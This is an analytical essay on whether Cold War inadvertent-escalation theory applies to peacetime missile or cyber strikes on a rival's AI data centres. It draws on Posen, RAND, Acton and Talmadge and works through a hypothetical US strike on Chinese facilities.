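# Inadvertent escalation theory and peacetime strikes on AI infrastructure

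## What the theory was built for, and what a strike on AI would change

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor's deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way the actor did not intend or foresee. Strategists worked on the idea during the Cold War to understand how a conventional war between nuclear-armed states could end in nuclear use that neither side had planned. In the last few years, some writers on AI policy have suggested that a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from building very powerful AI systems. Such an attack could also bring two nuclear powers to the edge of nuclear use, but it would come in peacetime, while the theory is about wars that have already begun.

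Two invented scenarios show the difference. In the first, two nuclear-armed states have been fighting a conventional war for two weeks. One side's air force bombs the other's air-defence radars to clear a path for its aircraft, and its navy hunts enemy submarines to protect its shipping. Both campaigns have conventional aims, but some of the radars also give warning of a nuclear attack, and some of the submarines carry nuclear missiles. After enough losses, the leaders of the state under attack may fear that they will soon be unable to detect a nuclear attack or retaliate against one, and they may consider using nuclear weapons while they still can.

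In the other scenario, the two states are at peace, with embassies open and trade continuing. Missiles then destroy several data centres where one state trains its most advanced AI systems. The attacked state's radars and submarines are unharmed. The damage alone gives its leaders no reason to think their nuclear forces are weaker, but they know that another nuclear power has bombed their country.

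### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

The US Air Force asked for a study of escalation after a 2004 war game in which escalation got out of control and surprised both players and controllers. The resulting study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), was written by Forrest Morgan and four co-authors at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant, so a threshold can exist for only one side.

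Escalation is deliberate when a state crosses such a threshold and its leaders recognise that the act could escalate the conflict. They may hope for a military advantage, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, or they may want to send a signal, for instance to punish an earlier act or to warn of worse to come. The escalation is still deliberate if they are quite wrong about the results.

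Accidental escalation comes from events that no leader intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The RAND definition also includes cases in which soldiers act deliberately but misunderstand or disregard what their government wants.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but fails to see that the act is escalatory. It may misunderstand how the opponent will view the act, misjudge the second- and third-order consequences, or both. RAND's main historical example is the Korean War. In late 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and officials raised and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did, and the war went on for two more years. Beijing had tried to communicate its intention,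 but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. For decades historians assumed that China's threshold for intervening was the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but Thomas Christensen's later work with Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), the political scientist Barry Posen used the term more narrowly. He studied the military competition between East and West in Europe in the 1980s, and how conventional operations on land, at sea and in the air could create pressure for nuclear escalation by threatening nuclear forces, as in the wartime scenario above. On his account, this pressure grows out of the normal conduct of the war and requires neither a mindless accident nor a preference for nuclear weapons.

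The RAND study calls Posen's work the preeminent examination of the subject and treats his European case as one example of a broader class. Neither of the study's historical examples involves a threat to nuclear forces. One is China in 1950, which had no nuclear forces. The other is the crisis of July 1914, when Germany's mobilisation plan sent troops into Belgium and so activated Britain's treaty commitment to defend it, although German diplomats were trying to keep Britain out of the war. Posen's case does depend on nuclear forces, but the war he analysed never happened, so his analysis is a projection from the forces and plans of its time. The broader concept has more historical evidence, most of which does not concern nuclear use.

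The difference between the two usages matters for strikes on AI infrastructure. Suppose a state bombs its rival's data centres, expecting a protest and a limited reprisal, and a general war follows. In the RAND sense, this may well be inadvertent escalation, because the attacker misjudged how the rival would see the strike. In Posen's sense, it is not inadvertent escalation until conventional operations begin to endanger nuclear forces. Bombing a data centre does not do that by itself, unless the site or its power and communications links also serve those forces.

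### Why the first blow is deliberate

An opening strike is a conventional attack that begins hostilities between states at peace. A government that orders one cannot plausibly claim that it didn't see a threshold. The RAND study lists attacks on the homeland among the few obvious thresholds, and notes that starting a war is often an escalation of the preceding crisis. An opening strike is therefore a deliberate escalation, and only what follows it can be inadvertent.

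Much of what follows the strike would also be deliberate. Leaders who answer missiles with missiles know that they are escalating, or at least keeping the fight at its new level. Escalation would be inadvertent if the target read the strike as the start of something larger than the attacker planned, or if either side's next military moves threatened something it did not know the other side was guarding.

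Some cases don't fit neatly into one class. The RAND study describes the classes as ideal types, and it mentions leaders who consider the risk of escalation but misjudge its nature or severity so badly that the result might be called inadvertent. An attacker who expected a week of reprisals and got a nuclear crisis would fit that description. The simplest approach is to split such a case into two parts. The attacker crossed into war deliberately, and the conflict then escalated inadvertently past the level the attacker had expected.

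The distinction matters because the two kinds of escalation have different remedies. Governments try to prevent deliberate escalation by deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that escalating would bring it too much harm or achieve too little. Deterrence cannot prevent inadvertent escalation, because the leaders involved do not realise that they have a choice to make. Someone has to tell them where the thresholds lie, but the state that knows may prefer to keep quiet. An American political scientist could say openly that a conventional war might leave the Soviet Union exposed to a nuclear first strike, but for Soviet leaders, according to the RAND study, saying so would have been unthinkable. The two remedies can also conflict. Reassurance intended to prevent a misunderstanding may suggest a reluctance to fight, and so encourage an opponent to escalate deliberately.

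### Preventive, preemptive and first strikes

A state launches a preventive strike to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when it does not expect the rival to attack soon. An example is bombing a data centre because the systems trained there may shift the balance of power in two years. A state launches a preemptive strike because it believes the rival is about to attack, as when it bombs an airfield where enemy crews are loading their aircraft for a raid.

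AI could bring preventive and preemptive strikes closer together. If a government believes that its rival will use a finished AI system against it at once, for example in a massive cyberattack, it may feel during the last weeks of development that an attack is imminent. But a strike at that point would still be preventive, because the government fears a capability that the rival does not yet have and an order that nobody has given.

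A nuclear first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. An opening strike on data centres would use conventional weapons and would not target the arsenal. But the target's leaders might have to judge which kind of attack they faced while the missiles were still in the air, without knowing what the missiles carried or where they would land.

### Who has raised strikes on AI

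In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international moratorium on large training runs. He was concerned with any country that broke the moratorium, and did not set out a theory of how rival great powers would behave.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that the great powers are already approaching a condition similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, if a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, and because every state can expect this, none dares to try. They consider the arrangement potentially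 stable, but think states would have to maintain it with care.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the researcher Oscar Delaney, restates the reasoning behind this. Artificial superintelligence means a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. The argument is that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone develops such a system, so they will stop the rival by force. They may launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or even kinetic (physical) strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure it needs for training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves call kinetic attacks likely unnecessary.

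MAIM is thus mainly a claim about sabotage below the level of open war, with missile strikes as the most extreme option. This complicates the point about deliberate first blows. The war threshold separates hostile acts that states treat as compatible with peace from acts they treat as the start of a war. A missile attack on a rival's territory plainly crosses it, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack that ruins a year of AI training does. If a saboteur expected the target to treat the cyberattack as one more hostile act in peacetime and was wrong, the first act would itself be inadvertent escalation.

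The idea of strikes on China in particular got wide attention in late summer 2026 through the work of Jacob Stokes, who served on the national security staff in the Obama administration and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), of which he is the lead author, appeared on 27 August. CNAS defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can achieve human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. The paper's recommendations to American policymakers include a scenario exercise on intervention against a Chinese AGI programme, to explore when and how Washington might step in. They also include diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Neither the executive summary nor the introduction mentions military strikes.

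Some of the CNAS text weakens the case for a strike. A state that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. The text also divides the future into phases, from a time when both states are pursuing AGI to a time when both have it, and warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. This is a problem for anyone planning a preventive strike, who would need to know that the rival was close to AGI but did not yet have it.

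The press went further. Wilkins (2026) put the most dramatic option in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented it as something Stokes had told Washington to do. TechRadar also said the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but CNAS expressly makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge and only assumes a world in which it is imminent or exists. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objected to talk of a "preemptive strike", although stopping China from reaching AGI first would be a preventive rather than preemptive aim.

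TechRadar's quotations from Stokes are more careful than its headline. He says cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but bombing "would cross a major threshold". He calls kinetic attacks "the final option", the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation. According to press accounts of an online event about a week after publication, Stokes wants US agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes. If the accounts are accurate, he wants the government to study strikes and has not urged it to carry them out. His remark about the threshold fits the classification above, since an attacker who bombs knowing that this crosses a major threshold is escalating deliberately.

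TechRadar also cites Iran's missile attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026 as a sign that bombing can be effective against AI systems. The attacks are some evidence of what missiles do to data centres. But Iran was already in open conflict with the United States, so the attacks are almost no evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would react to losing its data centres.

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote *Dangerous Thresholds*, has since written about the AGI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If they are right, the case for an opening strike depends heavily on believing that being second means lasting defeat and that bombing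 would prevent it.

### Which mechanisms need a war?

The wartime scenario and the data-centre scenario can involve the same two states with the same arsenals, but only in the wartime scenario have they been fighting for weeks before leaders face their first nuclear decision. For each mechanism in the theory, we therefore need to check whether it would still create pressure towards nuclear use without a war already under way.

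For some mechanisms of inadvertent escalation, it seems easy to tell whether they need a war. The gradual loss of nuclear forces that worried Posen has no time to occur in a single volley at data centres, which would not sink any submarines. A state can misjudge its rival's thresholds in peacetime too, and the RAND definition covers confrontations as well as wars. A false reading of incoming missiles is one of the harder cases, because peace might make leaders less inclined to suspect a nuclear attack but would also leave them less prepared for any attack. If every mechanism needs a war, an opening strike is dangerous because it may start one, and the existing theory applies from that point on. If some mechanisms operate from the first hour, the strike carries a nuclear risk even when both governments would be content to stop after a single exchange.

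## The classical theory and its wartime assumptions

Each of the main accounts of inadvertent escalation depends on effects of a conventional war, such as the loss of several submarines or a warning satellite.

### Posen's causal chain

Posen traced the danger to three causes: the security dilemma, the preference of military organisations for offensive operations, and the fog of war.

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Scholars often use the idea to explain peacetime arms races, but security dilemmas can also arise during a war. In the earlier wartime scenario, the air force bombs radars to protect its aircraft, and the enemy loses warning as a result. The enemy can hardly dismiss this loss as a side effect, because its safety depends on a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

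Military organisations tend to prefer attack to defence because an attacker can choose the time and place, follow a rehearsed plan, and force the enemy to react. Officers therefore tend to plan attacks on the enemy's bases, which may hold nuclear as well as conventional forces. Civilian leaders rarely study these plans, so they may approve a campaign without realising that it threatens the enemy's nuclear forces.

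The fog of war is the uncertainty in which leaders and commanders act. Reports arrive late, contradict one another or stop altogether. When a missile submarine fails to report, its government may not know whether an enemy torpedo sank it or its radio broke down. If a torpedo did sink it, the enemy's government may not yet know that its own navy fired. Neither government can easily explain itself to the other or trust the explanation it receives.

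Together, these causes produce the nuclear pressure in the wartime scenario. Offensive plans bring conventional forces into contact with nuclear ones, the losses make the target's leaders fear for their ability to retaliate, and the fog of war makes it hard for them to tell whether the attacker means to disarm them.

### Submarines on NATO's northern flank

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) applied this reasoning to NATO's northern edge. Soviet missile submarines operated largely in the Barents Sea, off the Kola Peninsula and close to northern Norway, a NATO member. According to *US maritime strategy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, NATO operations in the area could also endanger Soviet naval and land bases and parts of the Soviet early-warning system.

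In a European war, NATO would have needed convoys to bring troops and supplies across the Atlantic, and Soviet attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, threatened them. NATO could wait for the Soviet submarines at barriers, where its own submarines, aircraft and sensors covered the waters the Soviets had to cross on their way south. The US Navy wanted to go further, and under its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s it planned to send aircraft carriers north to strike the Kola Peninsula and to send attack submarines against the Soviet missile submarines.

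One argument for hunting Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war was that the Soviet navy would have to keep its best attack submarines at home to protect them, so fewer would reach the Atlantic. To Moscow, however, the hunt would have looked like an attack on its ability to retaliate. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, Posen recalled objecting that NATO's doctrine of flexible response aimed to prolong the conventional phase of a war, but sinking missile submarines would have turned that phase into the start of an attack on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. He feared that Soviet leaders might see it that way and, under pressure, use a few nuclear weapons, not the whole arsenal, to warn the United States to back off.

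It's debatable how much of this would have been inadvertent. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) described all but the newest Soviet missile submarines as detectable and targetable, and called for a way to neutralise them. An admiral who shared that aim would be threatening the submarines deliberately. The escalation would still be inadvertent if the political leaders who approved the campaign expected the war to stay conventional and did not foresee how Moscow would react to the losses.

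Posen also thinks the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy was going to do, and so planned to turn the Barents Sea into a defended bastion. This reduces the role of the fog of war in his example, since the attacks would not have surprised Moscow. But Moscow would still have lost the submarines, so the pressure on Soviet leaders did not depend on a misunderstanding.

Supporters of the Maritime Strategy believed that threatening the submarines would help deter a Soviet attack on the West. Posen knows of no research in the Soviet archives that could settle whether it did. He would have relied on the barriers and held the submarine offensive in reserve, because the mere existence of American attack submarines already forced the Soviet navy to keep its best boats at home. But he doubted that the US Navy would hold back. A missile submarine is much easier to find if an attack submarine can follow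 it as it leaves port, and he feared that the Navy would press for a surge into the Barents Sea during a crisis. A surge could have started an unnecessary war. This part of his argument applies even before any fighting, in a crisis where both sides are preparing for war.

### Acton's three mechanisms

The submarines Posen wrote about operated close to the expected fighting. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the argument to nuclear command-and-control equipment in space or far from any likely battlefield. This equipment includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack and the transmitters and aircraft that carry orders. Much of it also serves conventional forces.

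American early-warning satellites detect the launch of nuclear missiles, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ballistic missiles. An enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases would therefore have a good military reason to disable the satellites. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, calls this an incidental attack, because the attacker wants to weaken its opponent's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear ones. Such an attack could lead to escalation through crisis instability, misinterpreted warning or the damage-limitation window.

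**Crisis instability.** The target fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, and so feels pressure to use them first. (Formal models define the term more strictly, by what each side gains from striking first.) Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe several ways in which an American conventional campaign could cause this fear in Moscow or Beijing:

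- The United States might destroy Russian early-warning radars to protect its satellites, because the radars also track objects in space. Moscow could take this as the first step in an attack on its nuclear forces.
- The US Navy might hunt conventionally armed submarines, and the enemy might be unable to tell whether its missile submarines were targets too.
- American forces might hit nuclear weapons by mistake, for instance Chinese nuclear missiles that look like conventional ones.
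- American hackers might enter a dual-use network only to collect intelligence, and the defenders might think the code was there to damage it.

The target would probably not launch at once, but it might move its mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats. Washington could then mistake these precautions for preparations to attack, and respond in ways that confirmed the target's fears. Russia might also begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites, so that it could fire at very short notice if its ground radars were lost or detected an attack. Acton and colleagues think that in extreme circumstances Russia might use a small number of nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, but foreign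 officials and experts are more sceptical. In 2018, Acton and his co-authors thought the United States was unlikely to fear losing its own arsenal in this way.

**Misinterpreted warning** occurs when the target wrongly concludes that an attack on its warning or communications systems is preparation for nuclear use. Acton imagines a war in which Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are intercepting them. To get more missiles through, Russia attacks the US early-warning system. Washington might conclude that Russia is preparing limited nuclear strikes on the American homeland and wants to stop anyone from intercepting them.

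A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) explains why dual use makes such an attack hard to interpret. If American warning systems had only a nuclear role, an enemy's only reason to attack them would be to prepare for nuclear war. Because they also have a conventional role, the enemy may have a non-nuclear reason. American leaders could not rule out the nuclear explanation, and would have to judge the enemy's intent quickly with a damaged warning system. Such strikes are plausible. A Russian contribution to a 2017 Carnegie Endowment volume judges that Russia could hit radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska, though doing so might escalate the conflict.

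**The damage-limitation window.** American leaders might feel pressure to act even if they did not think a nuclear attack was imminent. US strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war by attacking enemy nuclear forces and intercepting the missiles that survive. This requires sensors that can find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. If China gradually disabled those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might fear losing the ability to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear, and so want to act before that happened. Expecting to lose the sensors could be enough to create this pressure. The idea applies only to states that plan to fight a nuclear war in this way, and Acton developed it for the United States.

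Acton considers nuclear use possible in the American cases, but thinks other responses more likely. Washington might threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, or it might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia to save its remaining satellites. Such strikes could be especially escalatory if the United States had avoided deep targets until then. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration went further and threatened to consider nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and control. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, called this threat disproportionate and warned that opponents might dismiss it as bluster.

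### What China would think the war was about

A government cannot tell what its enemy wants from military damage alone. A state that has lost a tenth of its missile launchers may see this as an ordinary wartime loss or as the start of a plan to destroy them all. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) therefore examines both the damage that an American conventional campaign could do to China's nuclear forces and how Chinese leaders would probably interpret that damage in wartime.

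The United States might attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences, and command and control systems solely to win the conventional war. But Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that it was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Wartime conditions might make them especially pessimistic. Talmadge argues that China might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, despite its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

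One reason to expect such a campaign is that the United States is used to fighting this way. *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay reprinted in Majalla, notes that the Pentagon developed its approach in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Serbia, none of which had nuclear weapons. China has them and has mixed them with its conventional forces, so a large campaign against its conventional forces would probably threaten its nuclear weapons too. The essay argues that the risk is higher than most policymakers and analysts believe, though not high in absolute terms.

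Panda and Acton, in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, give a similar example from Korea. American war plans rely on cutting the connections between an enemy's leaders and their forces. Even if Washington had no plan to overthrow Kim Jong Un, he might see this as an attempt to do so and risk using nuclear weapons. A leader who expected to survive the war might respond to the same attacks much more patiently.

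Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, disagreed with Talmadge, who had quoted his earlier estimate that the chance of a nuclear exchange with China was "somewhere between nil and zero". In his reply, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objected that she assumed the United States would immediately launch a full-scale air and missile assault, and that she ignored the very high nuclear threshold on both sides. The first objection matters because her mechanism depends on such an assault. If the United States confined itself to fighting ships and aircraft around Taiwan, China's nuclear forces would suffer much less and its leaders would have less reason to suspect a plan to disarm them. However, a limited war may expand, especially if the United States is losing.

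In *Article Review 85*, Nicola Leveringhaus (2017) praised Talmadge's work as a major contribution but called the debate around it predominantly US-centric. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) then examined the views of Chinese strategists. According to The World (2019), they spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community and read official and unofficial documents.

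They found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, and that this doubt is why they are confident a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. The strategists think that after one nuclear weapon had been used, both countries would have strong incentives to escalate quickly, before they lost their arsenals. Because the result would be mass destruction, they expect neither side to start a nuclear war. American decision-makers are less sure that a war would stay conventional, but more confident that they could keep nuclear use limited.

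This is evidence against Talmadge's account in one respect. If Chinese leaders share the strategists' view, they should have little interest in using a limited nuclear strike to make Washington back off, because they would expect it to lead to an unlimited war. But the interviews took place in peacetime, with strategists who mostly did not expect their nuclear forces to be in danger. We cannot infer from their answers what Chinese leaders would do after several weeks of losing missiles and communications.

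Cunningham and Fravel warn that this confidence may prevent China from noticing nuclear risks as they develop. *Dangerous Confidence?* attributes it to the long separation of nuclear and conventional strategy in China, organisational biases, and China's ability to put pressure on an opponent with space, cyber and conventional missile weapons instead of nuclear ones. Acton and colleagues argue that Chinese and Russian leaders who consider inadvertent escalation unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime. They also argue that such leaders are more inclined in wartime to put the worst interpretation on ambiguous events, because they do not consider that an attack on their nuclear forces might be a side effect.

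*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, a later article in *International Security*, goes further and rates the risk in a major war as extremely low. It covers the fear of losing nuclear forces before using them, unauthorised or accidental use, and attempts at damage limitation. So specialists who agree that a conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces still disagree about how likely that pressure is to lead to nuclear use.

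### The conditions that war supplies

The mechanisms draw on different features of a war, and more than one of these features is often necessary.

| Mechanism | What the target's leaders fear | What the war contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on missile submarines | Losing the ability to retaliate | Accumulating losses; poor information about their cause |
| Crisis instability | Losing nuclear forces before they can use them | Losses or degraded sensors; forces on alert |
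| Misinterpreted warning | An imminent nuclear attack | Degraded sensors; an enemy already known to be hostile |
| Damage-limitation window | Losing the means to blunt a later nuclear attack | Continuing loss of sensors; a belief that the war may turn nuclear |
| Pessimism about the attacker's aims | A plan to disarm the state or overthrow its leaders | Accumulating losses; an enemy already known to be hostile |
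| Unauthorised use | Losing contact with their own nuclear forces | Delegated authority; damaged communications |

A large nuclear force can usually survive the loss of a few submarines, missiles or aircraft, so its leaders will worry more about continuing losses than about a single sinking. Such losses take time to accumulate and require an enemy who keeps attacking. The damage-limitation window works similarly, except that the losses are of sensors rather than weapons.

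Damage to sensors deprives leaders of information. Less obviously, it also makes them ask why the enemy attacked the sensors. In wartime, there is usually a conventional military reason. The Acton paper from 2019 gives an example from the Baltic states, where NATO had few forces and depended on reinforcements. In a war there, the United States would probably have struck targets deep inside Russia, including command systems, to gain time for the reinforcements to arrive. If NATO had kept more troops in the region, it would have had less need to attack those systems.

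Alerts shorten the time in which leaders can correct a mistake, and they are ambiguous. Perkovich (2026) points out that a government may change the posture of its nuclear forces to prepare a launch, to show an opponent how serious the situation is, or to make the forces harder to destroy. Several of these purposes can apply at once. Acton thought China might temporarily adopt launch under attack during a crisis, which means firing its missiles after detecting an incoming strike but before the warheads land. An attack on Chinese early-warning systems would then be much more dangerous than if China planned to absorb a strike before retaliating.

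Delegated authority lets officers use nuclear weapons without a new order from national leaders. Leaders may grant it if they expect the enemy to cut their communications. If an officer then fired without good reason, the escalation would be accidental, but leaders would have delegated the authority deliberately in response to the conventional war.

Finally, the two sides in a war already know that they are enemies. This makes a nuclear explanation for an ambiguous attack more believable, because a state that has been bombing its opponent for weeks has shown that it accepts great risks. But the opponent can also see that its enemy has aircraft and convoys to protect, and may accept this conventional explanation for an attack on a radar. An opening strike would come before a war had created any of these conditions, though a long crisis might already have created some.

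### Evidence without a test case

Acton and Talmadge, like Posen in his study of Europe, reason causally about a war that has not happened. All three start from where states keep their forces, what those forces can reach and how militaries plan and exercise, and work out what a conventional campaign would do to nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The appendices to Posen's book also contain quantitative models of attacks on air defences, of losses and the widening of the front in a ground war, and of submarine barriers. Such models can help to estimate how many submarines or radars a campaign would destroy, but not how many losses it would take before a government used nuclear weapons.

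Historical evidence supports one part of the argument, that governments misread each other's forces. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) describes how, during the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to begin its own. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near Korea as a conventional signal. The aircraft had lost their nuclear role in 1994, but North Korea described one exercise as a nuclear bombing drill. That description may have been propaganda, so this case is weaker evidence than the one from 1973.

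Neither episode led to nuclear use, and no government has ever used nuclear weapons because a conventional attack endangered its nuclear forces. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, since nuclear powers have never fought the long, large-scale conventional war it describes. Posen said of his own case in the interview with Filipoff, "Fortunately we never ran the experiment." So nobody has observed the theory's last step, in which a government that fears losing its arsenal decides to use it. Acton thinks estimating the likelihood of such escalation is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

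## Which classical mechanisms survive a start from peace

Suppose the United States fires forty conventional missiles at three data centres in China. There has been no crisis, China's nuclear forces are at their usual readiness, and the American plan avoids radars, satellites, air bases and command posts. Washington wants to delay a Chinese AI project and expects a protest and perhaps a limited reprisal. This example uses China because much of the recent debate about such strikes concerns it, and because analysts have recently published a good deal about how it would detect an attack. Some of the answers would be different if the target were Russia or the United States.

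### The first hours

China's first warning of a strike depends on the weapon. A boost-glide weapon takes off on a rocket and then releases a glider, which can change course on its way to the target. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket's hot exhaust. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, relays the Pentagon's estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. But Acton points out that a glider would be largely invisible to radars built to warn of ballistic missiles. The command centre might therefore have a satellite report of several launches that no second sensor supports.

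Cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft, would give even less warning. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that a cruise missile's infrared signal is weak compared with a ballistic missile's, so the satellites might miss it. An air-defence radar might detect a few missiles near the coast, or the first sign of the attack might be the explosions, perhaps an hour or more after launch.

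Officers who do see the missiles coming have to guess where they are going and what they carry. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) lists three fields of new missile silos, at Yumen, near Hami and near Ordos. A glider bound for a data centre in Gansu province could seem to be heading for the silos at Yumen, in the same province, while one bound for Shanghai probably would not.

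The officers can see that forty missiles are far too few to destroy hundreds of silos. But an attacker could use a small salvo to blind China before a larger attack. Defence24's *Launch on warning*, an analysis on a Polish defence news site, reports a count of at least seven large warning radars at six sites in China. Forty missiles might be enough to attack all of them.

Much of this uncertainty ends when the missiles land and the explosions are conventional. A government that feared nuclear warheads then knows that these missiles carried none, but it still doesn't know whether more are coming.

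Reports of the damage would come in over working telephone lines, but they could still be confusing. Large data centres often serve many customers. If a ministry or a military unit kept some of its systems at a struck site, those systems would fail too, and officials in Beijing might not know for a while whether the missiles or a separate cyberattack had caused the failure.

China's leaders might hold their first meeting two hours after the launch. Their nuclear forces are unharmed, their radars and satellites are working, and the American embassy is open. Washington has probably sent a message that the strike is over. The leaders must decide whether to believe it, how to retaliate, and whether to raise the alert level of their nuclear forces in the meantime.

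They could also threaten nuclear use. Cheng describes a Chinese military text from 2004 that lists conventional attacks on energy infrastructure and on political and economic centres among the situations in which China might make nuclear threats. An attack on three data centres and their power supply could arguably qualify. But the text also reaffirms China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It is more than twenty years old, and Cheng notes that it may be a bluff meant to deter conventional attacks.

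### Losses, confusion and offensive plans

In Posen's account, the gradual loss of nuclear forces drives escalation. Striking a Chinese data centre would not cause such a loss, even if the strike were repeated each time China rebuilt. That loss would begin only if the fighting spread to China's forces, and by then the conflict would be the kind of war that Posen studied.

The fog of war would remain, but it would obscure motives more than facts. With their sensors and communications intact, Chinese leaders could find out fairly quickly what had happened. Without a war to provide a conventional reason for the strike, though, they would struggle to work out why the United States had attacked and whether AI was the whole reason.

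Talmadge's argument about how Chinese leaders would interpret an American campaign therefore still partly applies. She expected weeks of losses to make them pessimistic about American aims. A surprise attack in peacetime could do so within hours, because it would show that Washington was willing to bomb a nuclear power without a war in progress. But the strike itself is some evidence of limited aims, because if the United States had wanted to disarm China, it would have made little sense to use its one chance of surprise on data centres.

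Whether the military preference for offensive operations matters depends on what the attacker's planners add to the target list. An air force that must destroy three defended sites deep inland will want to be sure of success, especially if it has to send aircraft as well as missiles. Its planners may ask to bomb the air-defence radars along the route and the bases Chinese fighters would use.

Planners who expected China to retaliate against American bases with conventional missiles would also have a reason to strike the command centres for those missiles. According to Panda and Acton, the Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on such centres could inadvertently damage China's nuclear command and control and create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. Russia would present a similar problem. A Carnegie Endowment study found that Russian nuclear and general-purpose forces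 shared sites, for economic and administrative reasons rather than to deter attacks. An attacker that bombed an ordinary-looking Russian base to protect its own aircraft might therefore hit nuclear forces too.

In peacetime, civilian leaders can spend months on a plan for three targets and remove anything that might threaten nuclear forces, whereas in a war they might have to approve hundreds of targets a week. But a surprise attack needs secrecy, which may exclude the specialists who know what else a particular radar does. This mechanism therefore survives only if the attacker fails to prevent it, which could happen without the attacker noticing.

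### Missiles in the air

In Acton's main examples, misinterpreted warning begins with an attack on the target's warning or communications systems. The strike on the data centres hits neither, so the mechanism does not operate in that form. But leaders could make the same mistake about missiles in flight, even if all their sensors were working.

The mistake would be most dangerous if the target planned to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles landed. The United States keeps this option, and Russia's radars give Moscow the ability to do the same. China appears to be building it. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had all three elements of a rudimentary version:

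- sensors that can detect and track an incoming nuclear strike
- nuclear forces that can launch at short notice
- a command system that can decide and send orders in time

They did not think China had made the shift yet. China wrote in its arms control paper that it was improving early warning and rapid response. The Arms Control Association notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim that China is making progress towards a launch-on-warning capability.

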